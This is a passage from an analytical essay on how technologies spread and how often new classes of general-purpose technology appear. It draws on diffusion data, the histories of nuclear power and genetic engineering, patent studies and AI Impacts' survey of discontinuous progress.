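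Lags were getting shorter long before there were digital layers, so these figures support the argument about installed layers less than they appear to. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Starting from electricity's 57 years, the trend alone would predict a lag of about 14 years for the internet, which explains most of the difference between them without any special role for computing. Steelmaking with pure oxygen, which dates from 1950, had an average lag of 16 years, about the same as the personal computer.

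The internet's adoption lag also depends on the starting date. Comin and Hobijn use 1983, when ARPANET adopted TCP/IP. Starting from ARPANET's first connections in 1969 would give a lag of 22 years with the same adoption dates. An estimate that starts when a new layer is ready leaves out its development time, which makes nested technologies look faster than they were.

More recent figures include some exceptions. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the data to 31 technologies. The table shows some of its estimates. The last column gives average intensity of use as a percentage of the level in advanced economies, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

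| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Electric cars could use existing roads and power grids, and solar panels could feed those grids, but both spread slowly because for decades they were too expensive to compete with the alternatives. Existing infrastructure removes one cause of delay, and it helps most when a new technology needs little else. Mobile operators, for example, could add 4G equipment to masts and networks they already had.

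### First use and deeper use

A country can start using a technology early and still use little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured arrival date and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They estimated the arrival date from the shape of the growth curve, as before, and intensity of use from the curve's height, after adjusting for national income, since richer countries buy more of almost everything.

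They found that over the past two centuries, the delay before new technologies reach poor countries has shrunk, and they now arrive almost as soon as in rich ones. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use each technology is wider for recent inventions than for old ones. On average, countries outside the West used a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries. In their model, differences in the spread of technology account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries since 1820. Late arrival explains much of that growth in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains most of it in the twentieth.

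*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier study by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, seems to contradict this. It found that countries' levels of use converge by about 4% a year for a typical technology, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Both findings can be true, because countries that start late can catch up in their use of one technology while each new technology leaves them a larger gap to close.

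Fink and colleagues think digital technology may be ending this pattern, because developing economies match or exceed advanced ones in the three latest generations of mobile network they studied. But for these networks they measured how many people live within range of a signal, regardless of whether or how much they use it. The internet figures count users, and they still show the old pattern. The average lag is only six years, but average use is 44% of the level in advanced economies, even after allowing for income.

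## Nuclear energy and genetic engineering

Nuclear energy and genetic engineering came from laboratory research on atoms and bacteria, not from the series of technologies that runs from electricity to the web. Each harnessed a natural effect that no earlier technology had used, so new classes of technology kept appearing during the electrical age. But neither has yet changed the economy as much as electricity or the computer did.

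### Energy from splitting atoms

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei had split in two, a process they named fission. Each split releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction runs at a steady rate if, on average, one neutron from each split causes another split, and it accelerates if more than one does.

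Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, in a stack of graphite blocks and uranium. A physicist controlled it by pulling out a rod by hand, and at first it produced about half a watt.

The European Nuclear Society's *Fuel comparison* puts the heat from complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 at about 24 million kilowatt-hours, 3 million times the 8 kilowatt-hours from burning a kilogram of coal. No power station comes close to that ratio, because uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and ordinary reactors use little of the rest. The next table is based on the World Nuclear Association's *Heat Values of Various Fuels*.

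| Fuel | Heat per kilogram, in megajoules | Relative to hard coal |
|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 25 | 1 |
| Crude oil | about 45 | about 2 |
| Natural uranium in an ordinary reactor | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Natural uranium in a fast reactor | 28,000,000 | 1.1 million |

A fast reactor gets much more energy from uranium because it converts the common form into plutonium and splits that too, but very few are in operation. For ordinary reactors, the European Nuclear Society gives a ratio of 14,000. Its figures imply coal with a higher energy content, and they compare electricity, which coal stations produce from heat more efficiently than reactors do.

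### Another way to boil water

In the most common type of power reactor, uranium fuel heats water to about 300°C, under enough pressure to keep it liquid. The hot water flows through metal tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. The steam turns a turbine, which drives a generator, and the grid carries the electricity to customers. Only the source of heat is new, since power engineers were already using steam turbines, generators and grids before the First World War.

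This design came from the US Navy. The economist Vernon Ruttan recounts in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) that the Navy decided in 1950 to develop a water-cooled reactor for its first nuclear submarine. That work led directly to the country's first large civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Seven prototype plants of various designs were running in 1962. By the mid-1960s, the industry had settled on two designs, one from Westinghouse and one from General Electric, companies that had made electrical equipment since the nineteenth century. The utilities that bought the reactors did little nuclear research because they assumed a reactor was "just another way to boil water".

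Fission fails the function test in a power station, where it replaces a coal fire, but passes it in a submarine. A diesel submarine had to come up for air regularly so that its engines could recharge the batteries. A nuclear submarine can stay down for months because fission doesn't need oxygen. Fission had its most dramatic effect in weapons, where energy per kilogram mattered most. Conventional explosives had improved by only 20% on that measure in the century before 1945, according to AI Impacts, a research group.

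This enormous gain in energy did little for electricity customers because fuel is only part of the price they pay. Suppose a household pays 15 cents for a unit of electricity, of which 4 cents covers coal and 11 cents covers the power station, the wires and the staff. Even free fuel would cut the price by only about a quarter, and that saving would disappear if a nuclear station cost 4 cents more per unit to build and run.

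The paradigm test gives a mixed result for nuclear energy. Reactor design needed new physics and a new engineering profession, but established manufacturers built the reactors and sold them to their existing customers.

### A record output and a shrinking share

Nuclear power grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s. Its share of world electricity fell from 17.5% in 1996 to 9% in 2024, the lowest in four decades, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) also gives 9% for 2025, although reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours that year. The share fell because total electricity supply grew faster than nuclear output.

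Construction has also moved to China. According to pv magazine, the world started up 104 reactors over two decades and closed 101. China accounted for 51 of the new reactors and closed none, so the rest of the world closed nearly twice as many as it started up.

### Why reactors became so expensive

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Economists describe this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. A common guideline for reactors assumes 6%, which would cut costs by 17% over three doublings.

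American reactors, by contrast, became more expensive as the industry grew. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimated a learning rate of −115% across 107 American plants. This means that the cost per unit of capacity rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling of total capacity, or about tenfold over three doublings. The average could have hidden falling costs for particular designs, so they also looked separately at the four standard designs that Americans had built most. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. This does not prove that building more reactors made them expensive, because wages, rules and public opinion changed over the same years.

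To find the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase. The reactor had hardly changed, but engineers had to keep revising the plans around it, sometimes after work had begun. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for tools and materials, working in overcrowded areas or delayed by crews with conflicting schedules.

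Critics of nuclear regulation often blame safety rules for the high costs. The study tested this on the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Inspections and other safety measures that directly interfered with the work accounted for about 30% of the increase, and new designs for roughly another 30%. Most of the rest came from problems on site, such as poor morale and missing materials. But some of the design changes also had a safety purpose. For example, a new cooling system that needed less action from operators in an emergency led to a steel shell five times as thick. Safety requirements therefore probably caused more than 30% of the increase for this building, which was only a small part of the cost of a plant.

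In July 2026 the American nuclear regulator proposed dropping its requirement, about fifty years old, that companies keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" even when doses are already under the legal limit. It would rely on fixed limits instead. WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the regulator's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the rule to telling drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road with a speed limit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objects that workers and the public would receive higher doses so that the industry could save money. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that Nieh expects little change at existing reactors but thinks the new rule could speed up the design of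 new ones. The change would not address late deliveries or crowded building sites.

China's experience suggests that high costs are not inherent in fission. Liu, He and colleagues found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (2025) that China had halved its construction costs over two decades and then kept them stable. China builds standard designs in series. The World Nuclear Association reports that a Chinese reactor connected to the grid in 2025 took 62 months to build, compared with 163 for an Indian one. The cost findings call for some caution, because Eash-Gates and colleagues noted in 2020 that independently checked cost data from China were largely missing.

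Cheaper reactors would still mainly produce electricity, which customers already had. Ruttan counts nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, but it fits the definition poorly because most industries use it only through the grid, so they have nothing to invent around it. In 2006 he doubted that it could cut costs enough to make electricity a leading source of American growth again. Fission therefore clearly passes the phenomenon test but fails the growth test. The economic importance of a new effect depends on what new things people can do with it and how much it costs them.

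### Cutting and joining DNA

Reactors also produced cheap radioactive materials for laboratories. In 1952 the biologists Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used radioactive phosphorus to follow a virus's DNA into bacteria, which helped persuade other biologists that genes are made of DNA. Twenty years later, biologists learned to move genes from one organism to another.

DNA is a pair of strands, each a long sequence of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a C faces a G. Bacteria defend themselves against viruses with enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences. One enzyme, EcoRI, cuts at the sequence GAATTC, which would appear on average once in every 4⁶, or 4,096, letters of a random sequence. EcoRI cuts the two strands at slightly different points, so each piece has a short single-stranded end that sticks to any other piece cut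 by the same enzyme.

To put a gene into bacteria, biologists use an enzyme to cut both the DNA that contains the gene and a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide. When they mix the pieces, some copies of the gene stick to the open plasmids, and a second enzyme seals the joins. They then add the plasmids to bacteria, a few of which take one in. The plasmid also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, so a dose of the antibiotic kills the bacteria that have no plasmid. The survivors copy the new gene each time they divide, and with the right control sequences beside it they produce its protein.

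Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses in 1972. The following year, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria would copy recombinant plasmids, and soon showed that this also worked with frog DNA. Scientists worried about accidents and called for a pause on some experiments in 1974. The American government issued guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

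The first important product was human insulin. Boyer's company, Genentech, produced it in bacteria in 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly began selling it in 1982. Patients had used insulin from pigs and cattle, so for most the new drug was a refinement. Human growth hormone was a bigger change. Doctors had been getting it from the glands of dead people, which were scarce and sometimes carried a fatal brain disease. Bacteria could make as much as patients needed, without that risk. In the mid-1990s, farmers began planting soybeans with a bacterial gene that let them survive a weedkiller.

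Genetic engineering passes the phenomenon test because no earlier technology had used these enzymes to rearrange DNA. It also passes the function test. Plant breeders had been changing genes for thousands of years, but they could not move one from a frog into a bacterium. On the paradigm test, Ruttan reports that foundations and government agencies had paid for almost all of the research for more than three decades, mostly at universities and public laboratories. When drug and farming companies entered the field in the 1970s, they had to pay university laboratories for access to knowledge they lacked.

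Biotechnology has not passed the growth test. Ruttan expected it to produce the most important new general-purpose technologies of the early twenty-first century. It has since become essential to medicine and common in farming, but most other industries make little direct use of it.

### From cutting to editing

EcoRI is too imprecise for changing one gene in a living person. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so an enzyme that recognises a six-letter sequence would cut it in hundreds of thousands of places. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to direct a different bacterial enzyme, Cas9, to a chosen sequence. The method, known as CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, as a guide that matches about 20 letters of DNA. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, sequences of that length, so the chosen one will often occur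 only once in the genome. However, Cas9 sometimes cuts in the wrong place, at a sequence that differs slightly from the chosen one.

After the cut, the cell repairs its DNA. It often makes a small mistake that disables the gene. If researchers supply a corrected sequence, the cell can copy that instead. Biologists had edited genes before CRISPR, but they had to engineer a new protein for each target. With CRISPR they only need a new piece of RNA, which is far cheaper and quicker to make. CRISPR is therefore better described as a very large refinement of gene editing than as a new class of technology.

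British regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in November 2023, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. Doctors remove blood-forming cells from the patient, disable a genetic switch that stops the body making fetal haemoglobin, and return the cells. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug that researchers had designed in about six months for his particular mutation.

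### Can a new class become nested later?

Genentech's scientists made insulin in 1978 without a sequencing machine. Frederick Sanger had worked out the protein's amino acid sequence in the 1950s, and chemists could use it to assemble matching DNA. Biologists at the time read DNA sequences by eye, from dark bands on film.

Gene editing now depends on computers at almost every stage. A typical sequencing machine reads DNA in fragments of about 150 letters. Reading each letter of a human genome 30 times, to catch errors, takes about 600 million fragments, and software has to work out where each one belongs. The cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 two decades later. Researchers also use software to choose a guide RNA and to look for similar sequences that the editing enzyme might cut by mistake. Machines make the guide, and after the edit, researchers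 sequence the cells to see what changed.

A new class of technology can therefore become nested after it has begun, at least in some of its uses. Treating one baby's mutation would be practically impossible without sequencing machines and computers, but bacteria can still make insulin from a gene that chemists assembled in the 1970s. Genetic engineering began in test tubes with bacterial enzymes, though someone who first encountered it in a modern laboratory might take it for a branch of computing.

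Nuclear energy came to depend on older technologies much sooner. Fermi's first reactor needed no turbine or grid, but 15 years later the Shippingport power station needed both. Turbines and grids turned fission's heat into ordinary electricity, which limited what it could add to the economy. But sequencing and computing helped genetic engineers find useful changes to DNA faster, which gave them more to do. Some delays remain. The first CRISPR treatment still took 11 years to go from laboratory demonstration to approval, partly because doctors had to test it on patients.

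### Nanotechnology, announced in advance

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Economists usually recognise a general-purpose technology after it has spread, but Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed nanotechnology as one in 2005, when it still had few products. The US National Science Foundation had already forecast a market of $1 trillion a year by about 2015. Some enthusiasts even expected tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. Ruttan admitted in 2006 that he found it hard to separate solid assessment from hype.

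Two decades later, nobody has built the general-purpose atomic assembler. Many nanoscale products are useful, including sunscreens with fine mineral particles, televisions that use tiny crystals to produce purer colours, and the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells in some Covid-19 vaccines. But they have little in common except size. Better television crystals don't make vaccines cheaper or prompt vaccine makers to innovate, so nanotechnology lacks the single core technology that keeps improving, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe.

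The largest nanoscale industry is chipmaking, which was already shrinking its transistors before the forecasts. An analyst could easily reach a trillion dollars by counting the full price of every phone and computer that contains such a chip, but economists already credit most of that revenue to computing.

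## How often new classes of technology have appeared

*Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) lists 24 general-purpose technologies from the past 11,000 years, beginning with the domestication of plants and ending with nanotechnology. To qualify, a technology had to be recognisable as a single generic technology, start with much room for improvement and then spread across the economy, have many uses, and create many spillovers into other technologies. Forecasters can use such a list to estimate a base rate, which is how often these technologies have appeared in the past, as a first guess at how often they will appear in future.

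The table gives the book's list, with an added last column that names an earlier entry each technology runs on, not counting the materials it is made of.

| Technology | Period | Earlier entry that it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC | |
| Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC | |
| Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC | |
| Wheel | 4000–3000 BC | |
| Writing | 3400–3200 BC | |
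| Bronze | 2800 BC | Smelting |
| Iron | 1200 BC | Smelting |
| Water wheel | Early Middle Ages | Wheel |
| Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century | |
| Printing | 16th century | Writing |
| Factory system | Late 18th century | Water wheel, later the steam engine |
| Steam engine | Late 18th century | |
| Railways | Mid-19th century | Steam engine |
| Iron steamship | Mid-19th century | Steam engine |
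| Internal combustion engine | Late 19th century | |
| Electricity | Late 19th century | Steam engine or water wheel |
| Motor vehicle | 20th century | Internal combustion engine |
| Aeroplane | 20th century | Internal combustion engine |
| Mass production | 20th century | Factory system, electricity |
| Computer | 20th century | Electricity |
| Lean production (Toyota's low-stock methods) | 20th century | Factory system |
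| Internet | 20th century | Computer |
| Biotechnology | 20th century | None at first |
| Nanotechnology | 21st century | Computer |

Some of the dates are much later than the invention. Gutenberg was printing books in the 1450s, and Roman millers already had water wheels.

Ten entries date from before 1750 and thirteen from 1750 to 2000. Ten of those thirteen run on an earlier entry. A rule that excluded those ten would leave only the steam engine, the internal combustion engine and biotechnology from the later period. It would exclude electricity and the computer, so it is a poor way to identify new classes of technology.

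### From a list to a base rate

Thirteen new classes of technology in 250 years is one every 19 years on average. If arrivals are independent of one another and equally likely in any year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of arrivals per year. Here *r* is 13/250, or 0.052, so we should expect 1.04 arrivals in twenty years, with a 65% chance of at least one.

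The next table repeats the calculation with other rules for what to count.

| What counts | Arrivals, 1750–2000 | Average gap | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry on the list | 13 | 19 years | 65% |
| Only entries with many distinct uses | 9 | 28 years | 51% |
| Five separate classes | 5 | 50 years | 33% |
| Steam, electricity, information technology | 3 | 83 years | 21% |
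| The Industrial Revolution alone | 1 | 250 years | 8% |

The count of nine uses a stricter definition from a later review by the same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They distinguish technologies that have many uses from those used across most of the economy, perhaps for a single purpose such as transport. They prefer to include both, but the stricter definition requires many uses, which would exclude railways, steamships, motor vehicles and aeroplanes.

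The five separate classes are the steam engine, the internal combustion engine, electricity, the computer and biotechnology. Each has its own working principle, and the other technologies on the list mostly apply one of these principles or reorganise work. The internal combustion engine is the most doubtful of the five because it kept the steam engine's piston and cylinder but burned the fuel inside the cylinder.

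The count of three is common among economists. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) gives steam, electricity and information technology as the historical parallels for AI, and judges that AI is likely to be a distinct general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. The Industrial Revolution is the only entry in the last row because it is the only event since 1750 that clearly passes the growth test.

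The choice of period matters as much as the choice of entries. A count that starts in 1750 will include the Industrial Revolution because people choose that date for that reason. Counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions as two events in about 10,000 years lowers the chance of another in twenty years from 8% to 0.4%. In the longer list, six of the thirteen technologies arrived in the 150 years before 1900, a rate that gives a 55% chance of another in twenty years. Seven arrived in the century after, which gives a 75% chance. New technologies may be arriving faster, but people who compile lists also know more about recent inventions and have had less time to see which ones disappoint.

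The arrivals were not independent, either. Railways and steamships followed from the steam engine, and cars and aeroplanes from the internal combustion engine. When events cluster, the gaps between clusters are longer, so a given twenty years is less likely to contain at least one event than the simple formula gives. If the thirteen arrivals were five clusters, the right figure would be closer to 33% than to 65%. With only five events, chance variation alone would make any figure from about 12% to 61% compatible with the record.

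These percentages refer to the arrival of some general-purpose technology in any field. To apply them to AI, a forecaster should first decide which row describes the event she has in mind, then combine the percentages in that row with evidence about AI. The first row is for the question of whether AI will be as important as the aeroplane, and the last is for whether it will be another Industrial Revolution.

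### The dispute over the category

Some economic historians doubt that general-purpose technologies are a useful category. Alexander Field argued this in 2011, in passages that Bekar and colleagues quote and answer. He wrote that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly improved on earlier pens. He also questioned whether the histories of steam, electricity and information technology have enough in common to justify a shared label. And he thought the steam turbine did more to make commercial electric power possible than the dynamo, which writers on the subject had credited.

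The economic historian Joel Mokyr's review of the 2005 book (Mokyr 2006) was friendlier but raised similar doubts. He pointed out that almost every machine contains screws, yet the list includes ships and not screws. If the wheel qualifies, he asked, why not the ball bearing, the pulley and the lever? He thought the list mixed up inputs to many different products, such as electric power and microprocessors, with technologies that deliver one kind of output that many people want, such as ships and printing presses. He also wondered whether "factory production" is a technique at all. Accepting both objections, and extending the second to mass production and lean production, would leave six of the thirteen modern entries and cut the twenty-year chance to 38%.

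Bekar and colleagues reply with a stricter set of traits. A general-purpose technology improves together with the technologies that support it, makes many later inventions possible, and contributes to changes in economic, political and social life. It has no close substitutes, is useful across most of the economy, and starts out crude. Screws and felt-tipped pens do not qualify because other fasteners and pens can replace them. Bekar and colleagues now define the technology of electricity as a body of knowledge about generating and distributing current, so neither the dynamo nor any other single machine has to be the critical one.

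They accept that some cases will be borderline and compare the category with others that economists use. The distinction between an oligopoly and a competitive market, for example, is useful even though no particular number of firms separates the two. This is a good defence of the concept for a theorist, who can build a model without knowing whether history contains 15 such technologies or 25. But it doesn't help forecasters estimate a base rate, because borderline cases make up much of the count.

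Bekar and colleagues' standard of proof adds to the difficulty. They argue that evidence can establish that a technology is general-purpose but can rarely establish that it is not, since further research might find the missing traits. They apply this argument to Moser and Nicholas's patent study of electricity, among others. Under this standard, technologies can easily be added to the list but hardly ever removed. The list has arguably grown already, because Bekar and colleagues hold that the laser has all six traits, although it was not among the original 24. The original list also omits nuclear energy, which Ruttan counts.

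Some economists define a general-purpose technology as one with a prolonged effect on the whole economy, and others expect it to cause a slowdown in productivity and then a surge. In their reply, Bekar and colleagues leave such effects out of the definition so that researchers can ask when they occur. They give the example of lasers, which surgeons, astronomers and supermarkets all use. Firms could fit lasers into existing ways of working, and no slowdown or surge followed. If Bekar and colleagues are right, the 65% in the first row is the chance of another technology with certain technical traits, rather than the chance of an economic upheaval.

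Defining the technology as an evolving body of knowledge also makes its arrival hard to date. Bekar and colleagues think the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that it didn't become one at any exact moment. That interval is twice the twenty-year window in the calculation. A forecaster therefore has to say whether she is predicting the arrival of the first crude version or of the mature technology.

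Mokyr especially valued the book's distinction between use-radical and technology-radical inventions. A use-radical invention does something very different from earlier technology but relies on known principles, like the printing press, which descends partly from the minting of coins. A technology-radical invention works on new principles and has no obvious predecessor, like the mechanical clock, the hot-air balloon, smallpox vaccination and X-rays. The first category is close to the function test and the second to the phenomenon test. None of the four technology-radical examples is on the list of 24, so a list of inventions that work on new principles would be different, and probably longer.

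### Several general-purpose technologies at once

The early theoretical models allowed only one general-purpose technology at a time, so the whole economy rose and fell with it. Carlaw and Lipsey, in *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs*, built a model in which several exist together, sorted into classes such as power sources, materials, transport equipment and forms of organisation. Technologies in the same class usually compete, as electricity did with steam, while those in different classes often complement each other, as electricity and computers do.

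The model has a basic research laboratory for each class of technology, which accumulates knowledge and produces a new general-purpose technology at random intervals. Applied researchers use one technology from each class to develop knowledge for industry, which the basic laboratories also use. When a new technology appears, each applied research facility switches to it only if it is currently more productive for that facility's work than the one already in use. If every facility rejects it, the laboratory keeps improving it and offers it again. Nobody in the model can foresee how good a technology will become.

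A facility's productivity depends on the geometric mean of the technologies it uses, each adjusted for how well it works there, so improving one technology has a limited effect while the others stay the same. With three classes (power sources, materials and transport equipment), a power source that is twice as good raises productivity by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%. If the new power source fits badly with the facility and makes the materials and transport equipment each 5% less effective, the factor falls to (2 × 0.95 × 0.95)^(1/3), a gain of 22%.

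Carlaw and Lipsey set up their model so that a new technology arrives every 35 years on average and improves along an S-shaped curve. Each technology delivers a tenth of its potential gain after about 70 years, half after 100 and 90% after 130. In a simulation covering almost six centuries, output grew by 1.9% a year with large swings around that trend, and no single technology's arrival determined the pattern. The 35-year average is an assumption, so it isn't evidence for a base rate. It is nearly twice the gap implied by the list of 24, which suggests that Carlaw and Lipsey don't rely much on an exact count, even though they helped compile the list.

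Bekar and colleagues describe a 2011 version of the model. In most runs, the effects of technologies at different stages cancelled out in the national figures. Growth changed visibly only when several technologies arrived or matured together, or when one was much more powerful than usual, as they think electricity probably was. When the modellers stopped new general-purpose technologies from arriving, the existing ones kept improving for a while, but returns diminished and growth eventually ended.

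The model offers an explanation for the steady growth of American income per person since about 1870. Growth stays steady only because new technologies make up for the slowing contribution of old ones. AI could be one of these technologies, keeping growth from slowing without raising the growth rate. The model shows that this explanation is consistent but doesn't establish that it is true, since the eventual halt in growth follows from the assumption that every activity has diminishing returns.

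### What patents show

Patents provide a much more detailed record than any historian's list, and three large studies have used them to measure novelty.

The American patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies involved. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied these codes in patents granted from 1790 to 2010. They treated a code's first appearance as a new building block, and the first appearance of a set of codes as a new combination. About 77% of the patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, but only 12% did by the end of the period. New codes became much rarer, while new combinations continued to appear at a steady rate relative to the number of patents.

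This fits Arthur's account of invention, but it is weaker evidence about new classes on the scale of electricity, because the system had well over 100,000 codes and most covered something small. The office also created new codes only once it had enough patents to need them, and then applied them to older patents. The newest building blocks may therefore have had no code of their own in 2010.

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compared the wording of millions of American patents going back to 1840. They gave a patent a high score if its text differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, for example because it introduced terms that many inventors then adopted. They classed the highest-scoring tenth as breakthroughs and found that these came in waves. Electricity and transport were prominent in the late nineteenth century,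 chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computing and communications from the 1980s.

Three waves in 170 years is much closer to the narrow count of general-purpose technologies than to the broad one. But each wave contained thousands of patents from several industries, so it resembles one of Perez's constellations more than the arrival of a single technology. Electricity also contributed to two of the waves, decades apart, and a count of waves wouldn't show that it was the same technology in both.

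*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) measures whether new work replaces the work it builds on. A patent's score is an average over the later patents that cite it or its predecessors. Each later patent counts as +1 if it cites only the new patent, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the predecessors. If six of ten later patents cite only the new one, two cite both and two cite only the predecessors, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A high score means that later inventors no longer needed to refer to what came before.

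Across 3.9 million American patents, the average disruptiveness score fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. But the number of highly disruptive patents stayed fairly stable, so the average fell mostly because there were more ordinary ones. Even taken at face value, the study does not show that new classes of technology have become rarer in absolute terms.

Flaws in the data may explain part of the decline. A patent with no recorded predecessors automatically scores 1 if anyone cites it, because no later patent can cite its predecessors as well. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) found many such entries in the data, especially in the early years, although most of the original documents did cite earlier work. It attributed the reported decline to the shrinking share of these entries.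 *Is there a secular decline in disruptive patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2024) found that the patent data also left out citations to anything before 1976, which made patents from around 1980 look more original than they were. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after excluding the entries without references. A smaller decline seems likely, but the size originally reported is not reliable.

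### Sudden jumps in performance

A new class of technology that is much better than what it replaces might show up as a discontinuity, a jump well above the past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the largest search for such jumps. The researchers wanted to know how likely a sudden leap in AI would be.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a metric stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later it reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth more than 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation.

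One study examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of chess programs. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and twelve had a large, robust jump. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
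| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
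| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Several of these events involved no new class of technology. The *Great Eastern* was a very large ship, the Paris Gun was a very large gun, and the George Washington Bridge was a suspension bridge with a very long span. The gun required no new principle, and Katja Grace (2020) suggests in *Discontinuous progress in history* that engineers could have built one earlier but had no reason to, since it sacrificed accuracy and explosive power for range and served mainly to frighten Parisians.

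Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a new natural effect coinciding with a jump in performance. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the strength of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in destructive power per dollar, so even in this case, whether there was a jump depends on the measure.

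The size of a jump also depends on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* represents a jump of 400 years if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. But naval ships had been growing along a steeper curve, and if merchant ships followed it, the jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years.

The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, including many that the public had suggested, so they treat the 32% of trends with a large, robust jump as a loose upper limit for technology in general. In a separate count using a looser standard, *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Both figures cover the recorded history of a technology or trend, often centuries, so they don't give the chance of a jump in a particular decade. In the AI Impacts data, the average trend had about one large,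 robust jump per thousand years.

Jumps were much more common in measures that capture only one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Grace reports an average of 4.6 jumps of any size per trend for these measures, compared with 0.7 for the others. A designer can produce a jump in one feature by neglecting the rest, but suddenly improving a product's overall value is much harder.

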